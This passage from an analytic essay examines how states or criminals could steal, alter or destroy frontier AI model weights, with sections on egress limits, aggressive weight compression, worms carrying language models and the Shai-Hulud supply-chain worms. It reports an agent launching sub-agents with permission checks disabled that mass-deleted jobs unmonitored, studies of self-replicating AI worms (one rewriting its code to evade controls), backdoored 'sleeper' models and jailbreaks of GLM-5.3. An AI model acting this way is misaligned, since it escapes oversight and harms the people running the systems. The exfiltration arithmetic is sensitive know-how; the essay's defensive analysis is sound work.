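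Outsiders cannot judge the remaining protections well. rud.is counts ten controls in the appendix, including limits on which programs may run and on where in the cloud the weights may be stored. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and did not say which six. It may have good reason to keep them from attackers, but readers cannot tell whether a redacted caveat describes a minor exception or a serious weakness.

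The same risk report describes a monitoring failure on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there, and outdated instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. An intruder who only read files on such a cluster would have been harder to notice, although other security monitoring might have caught them.

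The evidence about OpenAI is more limited. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, reached OpenAI's private code in a security test with help from Claude. To reach model weights from there, an intruder would still have to get past OpenAI's additional approvals and network controls. But an intruder would use shared systems such as the code repository to get closer to the weights, and an intelligence service has far more resources than a security company with a commercial AI model.

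Attackers are also getting faster. CyberScoop describes two cases from Anthropic's September report, both involving groups linked to the criminal gang ShinyHunters. In one, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In the other, attackers used a supply-chain breach to take more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A company whose defences were just adequate against OC3 attackers in 2024 could therefore drop below SL3 even if it weakened none of its controls.

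### What it would take to stop a state

RAND concluded in 2024 that protection against the most capable states would require measures well beyond normal commercial security. It recommended completely isolated networks for training and research on the weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It also called for new hardware that would let a model answer requests without letting anyone read out its weights, similar to the tamper-resistant devices banks use to hold encryption keys without releasing them. Thiergart's task force has been turning SL5 into a more detailed standard and produced a draft in 2026.

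The isolated networks would affect researchers most. At present a researcher can try an idea on the cluster from an ordinary laptop, install a library from the internet, and ask a colleague in another team for help. Behind an air gap, someone has to inspect each library before it comes in, and the researcher may have to work from a secure room. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta reports that these measures could slow the development and improvement of models.

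Thiergart warns of "prohibitive productivity costs" but gives no figure, and the loss would depend on how much of the research had to move behind an air gap. If isolation cut a company's research output by a fifth, for example, a year's work would take 15 months. That could be tolerable if every developer accepted the same delay, but a company that accepted it alone might lose its lead to a less careful competitor, whose weights would then be the more valuable target. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, has said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

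Some people doubt that even this would work. They argue that no system in daily use can be safe from a determined state, because daily use requires staff, suppliers, updates and connections, and a state needs to find only one weakness among them. Duqu 2.0 spent months inside Kaspersky, which supports this view. So does a *New York Times* report of 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI tools to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. Reuters relayed the report but, again, could not verify it. If it is right, organisations with compartments, vetted staff and decades of experience could not keep out a capable state.

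The sceptics are probably right that a state can eventually get in somewhere, but that doesn't mean it can take whatever it wants, since egress limits may give the defenders time to notice. Even the strongest states run only a few top-priority operations, so a company that stops everything below OC5 has removed most of the danger. Asking how much a theft would cost and how long it would take is more useful than asking whether a system is safe. Both companies could make theft much slower and more expensive. The second premise is the best supported of the three.

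### Why a state might prefer quiet operators

The obvious objection to the third premise is that a worm is more likely to be discovered than a targeted intrusion. A spy wants to reach one storage system unnoticed, and a worm infects many machines that have nothing to do with that goal. If each compromised machine carried an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, an operator who needed three machines would have about a 3 percent chance of being discovered, while a worm that infected 300 would have about a 95 percent chance. Real risks aren't independent, since a technique that gets past the security software on one machine will often get past the same software on the next, but more machines still mean more chances to make a mistake.

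Every copy of a worm is also a sample that defenders can capture. Once they have one, they can find its zero-days and get them patched, search other networks for the same code, and compare it with earlier malware, as Kaspersky did with the two versions of Duqu. A worm can also escape its developers' control, as Stuxnet did. A government that released a worm in an American AI company would have to consider what might happen if it spread to the company's customers or to a hospital, and how the United States would respond.

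Recent attacks have also relied mostly on human operators, who now use AI agents. *America's Endangered AI* (2026) recounts Anthropic's 2025 announcement that Chinese operators had used its models against around 30 companies, agencies and institutions. Fortune (2025) reported that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. According to the *New York Times*, Artex, the tool in the suspected breaches of US agencies, can automate attacks and let hackers move rapidly from one organisation to another. People operate it, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it copies itself.

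Tools like these weaken one of the traditional arguments for worms, that people are too slow. A state can now get much of a worm's speed while infecting fewer machines. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow who said China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. So they are unlikely to rely on worms out of habit.

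A worm does not have to spread as widely as it can, which weakens the noise objection. Flame's operators could switch its copying on and off, and Duqu 2.0 spread widely inside Kaspersky but went undetected for months. And if AI makes zero-days easier to find, the attacker loses less when one is exposed. CyberScoop reports that one of the operations Anthropic studied found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Some of those may not have been usable, but a state with a steady supply of zero-days could take risks that would have seemed reckless in 2010.

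### Where a worm has the advantage

A worm is most useful on an isolated network, where its operators cannot control it remotely and it has to act without instructions, as Stuxnet did. The more AI developers isolate their weights, as RAND recommends, the more a state would need either an insider or malware that can work alone. Isolation is still worthwhile because it removes the easier routes and leaves only the most capable attackers. It protects much better against theft than against sabotage, because a worm that enters the network to steal weights still has to get terabytes of data back out.

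Sabotage doesn't require malware to send anything back to the attacker. It may also require the malware to reach most of the machines, in which case infecting only three machines rather than 300 is no longer an advantage. Fast16 spread across a facility so that its computers would all produce the same wrong answers, and a state that wanted to corrupt or destroy work across a large training cluster might have a similar reason to spread its malware. A state that wanted immediate disruption, for example at the start of a war, would also be much less concerned about detection.

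A worm can also reach many organisations at once. A state may not know which company will have the best model next year, or which supplier offers the easiest way in. Malware that spreads through shared software could get it into several developers with little more effort than getting into one, and its operators could then choose where to look more closely. Agents such as those behind the 2025 campaign can do something similar, but unlike a self-contained worm, they normally depend on a model running on a provider's servers. The provider can cut off access, as Anthropic did when it found the operators who were using Claude.

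Finally, a state's worm can harm an AI developer without targeting it. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, first spread through Ukrainian accounting software and then crippled companies around the world. An AI developer that runs widely used software could be hit the same way. This possibility requires only a weaker form of the second premise, since a worm built for another victim would probably not be able to find the weights.

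The third premise is still the weakest. AI developers worry most about the quiet theft of weights from an internet-connected company, and for that a small team with stolen credentials and AI agents looks like a better choice than a self-spreading worm. The case for a worm is strongest when the goal is sabotage or when the worm must cross an air gap, which developers have mostly not built yet. If a state does use a worm for theft, it will probably resemble Duqu 2.0, spreading automatically inside the network while people decide what to take.

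## What an intruder could steal, alter or destroy

An intruder who reaches an AI developer's clusters could copy the model weights, alter the weights or the process that trains them, or destroy and delay the work. An intruder could also steal the company's research know-how, possibly without reaching the clusters.

Theft, alteration and destruction leave different signs. Copying model weights means reading very large files and sending a lot of data out of the network, while stealing an idea may look like an employee reading a document. An intruder who alters a model may send nothing out, and the only trace may be an unapproved change to code, data or weights. Destruction is usually obvious within minutes, although a worm that only slows the work could be mistaken for faulty hardware.

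### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that file out of the network would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days under a limit on outbound traffic of 1 megabit a second.

The limit only slows the theft, which helps if defenders are watching for it. If they have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and sets *p* at 0.1 percent, assuming that attackers would keep their activity inconspicuous. At that rate, even the 93-day theft succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

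A thief may also be able to send much less than a terabyte. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply and need the result to work straight away, but a thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a freely available model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it using about 0.01 percent as much training data as its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

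The reported 16-fold compression is closer to 14-fold (16 divided by 1.15). For a model that already uses one byte per parameter, the compression is about sevenfold.

| | Full file (1 terabyte) | At 1.15 bits per parameter (about 144 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| Time at 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit a second, with a 0.1% daily chance of discovery | 91% | 99% |
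| The same, with a 1% daily chance | 39% | 87% |
| The same, with a 5% daily chance | Under 1% | 51% |

It is unclear whether a frontier model would still perform well after such compression. Qwen2-7B, the largest model whose answers Brown and colleagues tested, did much worse than the smaller model. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent (guessing gets about 25 percent). They had repaired it with a twentieth as much data as they used for the smaller model, which may explain some of the loss. At about 3 bits it scored 65.5 percent, and compressing a model that much would still cut the 93 days to 35.

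Other results in the study suggest that larger models could be easier to compress. Brown and colleagues think a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. An intruder could send out a trillion-parameter model compressed that far in about 28 hours at 1 megabit a second. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, they measured only how much compression changed the weights, not whether the model still worked. Their formula also ignores the computing power a thief would need inside the victim's network to compress the weights, and using it might reveal the theft. Still, a developer choosing an egress limit should assume at least the sevenfold saving.

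### How low the limit can go

A company cannot limit a popular public service to 1 megabit a second. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That text alone comes to three terabytes a day, or an average of about 280 megabits a second. A limit on the whole service would therefore have to let through as much data every day as three one-terabyte models contain.

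Very low limits are more realistic for storage and research clusters, which have less reason to send data out. For machines that answer users, the company can set each group's limit close to its normal traffic and inspect the data that leaves. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech. Sending each user one image a day would increase traffic about fiftyfold, so a machine that sends out only text can have a much lower limit.

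Anthropic reported in 2025 that its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was copying weights. To introduce these egress limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems. In February 2026 it put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls for protecting weights. It gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for Claude.

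### Encryption and sealed hardware

Encrypting stored weights prevents someone who steals a disk or copies a backup from reading them without the key. It does little against a worm on a machine that runs the model, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data, such as model weights, while a machine is using it. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area, and it must prove cryptographically which software it is running before it receives the key. Other software on the machine should then be unable to read the weights, even with full administrator rights. This works only if the code inside the protected area has no serious flaws and both the main processor and the AI chips support the technology.

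The tamper-resistant hardware that RAND called for in 2024 would go further by sealing the weights in a separate module with one narrow connection. Its designers could fix the connection's capacity in the hardware, so that a worm controlling every machine around the module could not raise the egress limit. Sealing a finished model is much easier than sealing one in training, when thousands of chips constantly update the weights. Neither technology stops an intruder from sending the model requests and collecting its answers.

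For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof weight module ranked eighth. The module still has to be designed and built, whereas some hardware for confidential computing already exists.

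Neither technology appears among the ten controls in Anthropic's February list. Besides egress limits, the list includes a rule that only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems containing weights, and central logs that software checks for suspicious patterns. The list covers only notable controls, so Anthropic may have protections it does not mention. OpenAI's published measures also rely mainly on approvals and network controls. In 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, which it said the industry still had to develop.

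Brown and colleagues also tried training a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add at most a day or so to a 13-day theft. They then looked at changing the weights at regular intervals without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for one layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

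They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden signature that records when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short round of further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark cannot stop a theft, and to read it the developer needs the stolen weights, which an intelligence agency running the model in secret would have no reason to release.

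### Why a theft of weights cannot be undone

A company cannot change a copy of its weights on someone else's machine the way it can replace a stolen password. Thiergart points out that the thief can also remove the model's safety training and decide who gets to use it. The company can release a better model and wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

Anthropic contained contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. If the contractors had copied the model's weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

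No public report describes an intruder stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. Both leaks show that weights cannot be recalled once they spread. They apparently came from people with legitimate access, so they are weak evidence of how hard weights are to steal from outside.

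### Research know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. A state with a strong AI industry might therefore prefer the insight. The weights may also give the thief some of the know-how, because they reveal part of how the developer built the model.

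Egress limits don't protect insights that fit in a short document. Ten pages of plain text are about 240,000 bits by Brown and colleagues' count, and would take a quarter of a second to send under the limit that delays the full weights for 93 days. Experts at a RAND workshop said that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

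Weights can stay on guarded servers, but insights also exist in code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods an attacker might use, including six they added for insights, such as questioning former employees and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, which includes recruiting staff and getting them to talk, but also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials or poisoned software packages.

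A worm might therefore steal the information its operators want without leaving the office network. Duqu 2.0's operators sought much the same kind of information at Kaspersky. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own AI assistants could make this worse, because an assistant with access to most of the code may reveal details of a project to people who should not see them. Malware that controls an employee's account could presumably obtain those details by querying the same assistant.

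Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the information they need. For a small company, this may just mean not sharing sensitive research with every team. To defend against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, they recommend formal compartments and a ban on removable storage. For ordinary state operations, they recommend air-gapped networks and a ban on outside AI coding assistants. Stopping a state's highest-priority operations could require barring staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, banning remote work on protected insights and even providing on-site housing. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be very costly but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost, which depends on how valuable the insight is and how soon others would discover it anyway.

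The evidence that people steal know-how is stronger than the evidence that they steal model weights. Thiergart mentions an engineer who took more than 500 confidential documents about chip design from Google. In 2023, an intruder reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages, where researchers discussed their work.

### Altering a model or its training

After a theft, the company's own model works as it did before. If an intruder secretly alters the model, the company and its customers keep relying on it. They may have no reason to check it, so the harm can continue until somebody notices.

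An alteration could also spread to later models. Anthropic's February report says the company uses some internal models to produce training data and score answers during training. If an intruder altered one of those, later models could learn from its corrupted output. Anthropic's automated check on code changes also runs on one of its Claude models, so altering that model could weaken the company's defences.

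Silent alteration is probably harder than theft, because the intruder needs to understand the training process, get the change past the company's tests and hope that further training does not remove it. A company that discovers the change may be able to go back to an earlier copy, but it has to know when the change was made, and every model trained since then may be suspect. Theft is more likely, but a successful alteration could do more damage.

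No intruder is publicly known to have altered a frontier model, so the evidence that one could do so is indirect. Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that they had trained models to misbehave in response to particular cues, and that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This suggests that a hidden change could last, but the researchers had full control of the models, and an intruder would not. Fast16 and Stuxnet show that states have secretly sabotaged other kinds of technical work.

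Defences against copying don't necessarily protect against alteration. A limit on how much data can leave the network doesn't stop an intruder who changes files without taking any. A company can detect changes to a finished weights file by comparing the file with a recorded fingerprint. This doesn't work for sabotage during training, because the company then records the fingerprint of a model that is already corrupt.

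Control over changes to the training code is therefore especially important. Anthropic's automated reviewer compares the stated purpose of each code change with what the change does. As of February 2026, it mainly covered infrastructure code, because research code went into the company's main codebase less consistently. Anthropic also runs tests that check, for example, whether two machines that should not communicate can do so. These tests would catch some of the changes a worm might make to reach a training cluster, but not necessarily a small change to the training itself.

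In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) counted both the theft of weights and their deliberate, malicious modification as critical safety incidents. A developer is much more likely to find evidence of theft than of modification.

### Destroying or delaying the work

Developers would quickly notice a worm that wipes machines or deletes files. How much they lose depends largely on which copies survive. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so if the worm wipes only the machines running it, they may lose only the hours since the last save, plus the time needed to rebuild the cluster. If the worm also deletes the saved copies, they could lose months of training.

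Slower sabotage is harder to recognise because large clusters often fail anyway. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If a worm caused a few more failures each day, operators might blame a bad batch of hardware. Thiergart warns that such sabotage could waste enough computing power to put a developer far behind.

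The NotPetya worm destroyed data at companies around the world. In a separate incident, an AI agent at Anthropic mass-deleted jobs, which shows that software with ordinary access can disrupt a sensitive cluster even without an attacker.

How much a delay matters is less certain. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress could become so fast that a sabotaged developer never catches up. But Thiergart does not know whether the critical delay would be days, weeks or months, and the argument holds only if a rival is close enough to take advantage. In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress was not good enough by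 January. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tolerate a six-week delay, at least when it chooses the timing. A state would choose a worse time, and the company would have to investigate the intrusion before it could trust its clusters again.

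## Worms that carry a language model

Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya could infect a machine only if one of the fixed methods their developers had built in worked on it. A worm that carries a language model can examine each machine it reaches, choose a way in, and try something else if that fails. It can also run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on computers it has taken over. An AI company could not then end the attack by closing accounts, which is how Anthropic ended the one by Chinese operators that it discovered in 2025.

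Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven frontier models on the separate skills needed for self-copying and found that they did not yet have all of them. In 2026 three research groups went further, on machines they controlled.

### A new attack for each machine

In June, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow reported the test most like a corporate break-in. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each trial began with one infected machine and ran for seven days without human help. The worm had no advance information about the other machines or their flaws. It used an unmodified open-weight model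 from 2025 that could run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing.

Over 15 trials, the worm on average correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper gives the access rate as 73.8 percent, apparently as a share of the flaws identified. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

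Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to break into machines succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had picked a suitable method but written faulty code. It made up for these failures by trying again, often from a different copy of itself. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82 percent of the time, although some machines were much harder to break into than others.

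The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can turn a new security advisory into an attack within days gives companies much less time to install the patch than WannaCry did.

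The worm's main weakness was that it spread slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. At first, the number of infected machines rose fairly steadily instead of doubling repeatedly. A real attack might be even slower, because the researchers were short of hardware and ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs rather than on the captured machines.

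### Running the model on captured hardware

Guan and colleagues separately tested the missing step, in which the worm sets up its model on a captured GPU machine and launches a working copy there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had made this step central to its own study in May. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the group told AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that needs only one GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, excluding refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but it had to install a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 percent.

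In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start, and each copy broke into the next server through a different flaw. This proves that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first server, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. At those rates, with only one attempt per server, the full chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

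Anthropic's researchers asked whether such a worm could work without expensive chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported in October that a model with nine billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. That model ran at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a paragraph of 300 tokens would take almost 13 minutes.

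In a separate test, the Anthropic researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Zhipu AI, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Notes from earlier copies of the worm raised their success rate at setting up a model from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

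Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress and predicted that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect a worm on household devices to take days to double in number, but to be hard to eradicate because it would have no central point to shut down.

### What the experiments left out

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote in comments quoted by Nolan that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed." The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login.

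The first two objections matter for whether an AI system would start spreading on its own initiative, and Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Both objections matter much less here, because a state or a criminal would also launch the worm and tell it to spread. The missing login is a more serious problem, since breaking in is a large part of what a worm has to do. Anthropic's researchers accept this. Saxton reports that they treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

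Each study tested some of the steps and made others easier:

| | Finding a target | Breaking in | Running the model on a captured machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, but every machine had a known flaw or weakness | Yes | Tested separately |
| Air and colleagues | No, the instructions named the target | Yes, through one simple flaw per server | Yes |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes, among eight machines | No, access required no login | Yes |

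The targets in the first two studies also had no security software to detect or block the attack. A real company has many machines without an obvious flaw, and a worm that probes them all gives defenders more chances to notice it. The June worm's developers deliberately left out features for concealment. It is therefore unclear how long a similar worm would last in a well-defended network, or how much avoiding detection would slow it down.

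Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts thought it too soon to panic about the May results, though one of them, Casanova-Mazet, considered the rate of improvement "genuinely new". That seems the right reading of all three studies, which are weak evidence about what a worm could do to a frontier developer today but good evidence that models anyone can run are gaining the necessary skills.

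### What this does to the line between states and criminals

None of these worms was state-grade. They used no new zero-days or forged certificates, and they would not have stayed hidden for months. But they automated work that used to require skilled people. Attackers once had to choose between an expensive team of experts who could adapt to each target and a conventional worm that was cheap to spread but could not adapt. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm with a language model removes this trade-off.

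An amateur could afford the computing power. Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker, OC1, would pay for at least 500 hours, or about three weeks. After that, the victims' machines could supply the computing power. The software that directs the model is harder to build, and the Toronto team withheld important details of theirs. If an intelligence agency built a good version and lost control of it, criminals could reuse it, much as WannaCry's creators reused the NSA's leaked EternalBlue exploit.

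Criminals may also catch up on zero-days, which RAND's experts considered one of the clearer differences between them and states. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's newer open-weight model could build complete software exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability only five months earlier and restricted access to it. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability. Building an exploit for a known flaw is easier than finding a new flaw, so the model does not give every criminal a stock of zero-days.

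States would keep their advantages in recruitment, testing and patience. They could also use the new worms more selectively than criminals, letting one spread widely but acting only on the machines they cared about. So states are likely to differ from criminals less in how well their worms break into machines and more in how well they hide the worms and choose what to do with the access.

Attribution would probably become harder too, because a worm that writes new attack code for each machine gives analysts less to compare than they had with Duqu 2.0. The software directing the worm's model might still be recognisable.

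### Why an AI developer's GPUs are such useful hosts

Most computers cannot run a capable language model at a useful speed. Only five of the 33 machines in the June study were GPU hosts, and copies on the others had to send their requests elsewhere. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an intruder can reach and break into. A frontier developer has thousands of GPU servers, connected by fast internal networks.

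By a rough comparison, these chips are far more useful than household devices. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of Anthropic's study, relays an estimate that two million hijacked TV boxes would provide about as much computing power for AI as 40 H100 GPUs, which are common in data centres. On that estimate, a worm would need to infect more than 800 million TV boxes to match the 16,384 H100s that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

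The worm would also be less conspicuous at an AI developer. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, whereas the largest model that Palisade's agents copied took up about 119 gigabytes. A file transfer of that size between two machines in an accounts department would look very strange, but AI researchers move large models and start new copies of them every day. A suitable model may even be on the target machine already.

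A developer has good reason to watch its GPUs, because they are expensive and researchers compete for time on them. A worm that took over hundreds would delay other people's jobs. One that used a single GPU in a cluster of thousands would be much easier to miss. The unmonitored agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster went unnoticed until one of them deleted jobs.

A worm with a language model could also study an unfamiliar network after crossing an air gap, because the GPUs in an isolated training cluster would give it all the computing power it needed. Stuxnet, by contrast, had to carry its whole attack with it. The worm would still have to get in, and nobody has publicly tested such a worm on a real training cluster. But the possibility strengthens the case that a state might use a worm against a developer that had isolated its weights.

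### The ordinary defences that still work

Patching a single flaw was enough to stop WannaCry, but it would not stop a worm that can look for another way in. Each flaw a company patches still leaves such a worm with fewer options, as does removing software that a machine does not need. The company also has to fix weak passwords and careless settings, which accounted for many of the openings in the June study.

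The June network was flat, so every machine could connect to every other. Segmentation would have limited each copy of the worm to the machines in its own zone. Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation, along with zero-trust checks, which make it harder to move around a network with a stolen password. Defenders can use both without knowing which flaw the worm will try next.

Segmentation also helps against this type of worm because a copy on a laptop without a GPU needs a connection to a model somewhere else. If the office network cannot reach the GPU clusters or unapproved outside servers, that copy may be unable to plan further attacks. Shutting down one GPU machine would not be enough, because the June worm could switch to another. Blocking downloads from public model libraries helps less, since most of the successful agents in the May study copied the model from the machine they were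 already on.

The controls also need to be somewhere the worm cannot change them. Guan and colleagues sometimes saw their worm rewrite its own code to get around security controls on an infected machine. Their containment still held because they enforced it from outside the virtual machines. They also checked each machine independently, because they could not trust the worm's logs. An AI developer can do the same by enforcing traffic limits in the network and sending security logs to a separate system as soon as machines produce them.

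These measures work best if the company acts quickly. At the pace of the June trials, a security team that noticed the worm after one day would have about three infected machines to deal with. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, in which the median detection time at large organisations was ten days. By then, the June worm would have infected most of its network.

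## Credential-stealing worms that reached AI companies

Worms have already reached several AI companies, although criminals built them and they carried no language model. The best documented belong to the Shai-Hulud family, which first appeared in September 2025. In May 2026, a later version infected employees' computers at OpenAI and Mistral.

### How stolen credentials become a worm

Most modern software depends on packages, pieces of shared code that other people maintain. Developers download them from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and one package often brings in dozens of others. Installing a package can also run a script included in it. Anyone with the maintainer's publishing credentials can upload a new version to the registry.

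The worm starts when a developer or an automated build system installs a poisoned package. The package's script searches the machine for credentials and sends them to the attackers. If any of the credentials allow publishing, the worm uses them to release poisoned versions of the packages they give access to, which infect whoever installs them. Each copy runs only when the package is installed, but build systems install packages all day, and nobody has to direct the spread.

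The worm gets past the firewall because a developer requests the package, so the download is treated as ordinary traffic. It then logs in with genuine credentials. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), citing the experience of Sygnia, a company that investigates intrusions, reports that a single build machine may hold keys to source code, cloud accounts and live services. A worm there can reach all of them without breaking into any machine in between.

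The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) describes an August 2026 variant that checked 469 places on a machine for credentials, up from 189 in earlier versions. The new places included the settings files of AI tools.

### The TanStack compromise

Researchers attribute many of the 2026 attacks to TeamPCP, a loose criminal group that emerged in late 2025. Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the group's "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign had been running since 29 April 2026 and had already hit packages related to the business software company SAP.

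On 11 May the attackers turned to TanStack, a popular set of free tools for building web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. They did this by getting their code into the project's automated release system and taking a short-lived publishing credential that the system created for itself. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) found no sign that they had stolen a maintainer's password or npm token.

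Packages on npm can carry a provenance record, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced them. These records help customers spot a package that a thief has published from another machine. The malicious versions of TanStack's packages came out of TanStack's own release system, so their records were valid. Strobes, a security company, concluded that automated provenance checks could not distinguish the malicious versions from legitimate releases.

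A valid record therefore showed where a package came from, but not whether the maintainers had approved its code. The TanStack attackers only had to combine methods that others had published, whereas Flame's developers needed a new cryptographic attack to obtain a signature that computers would accept.

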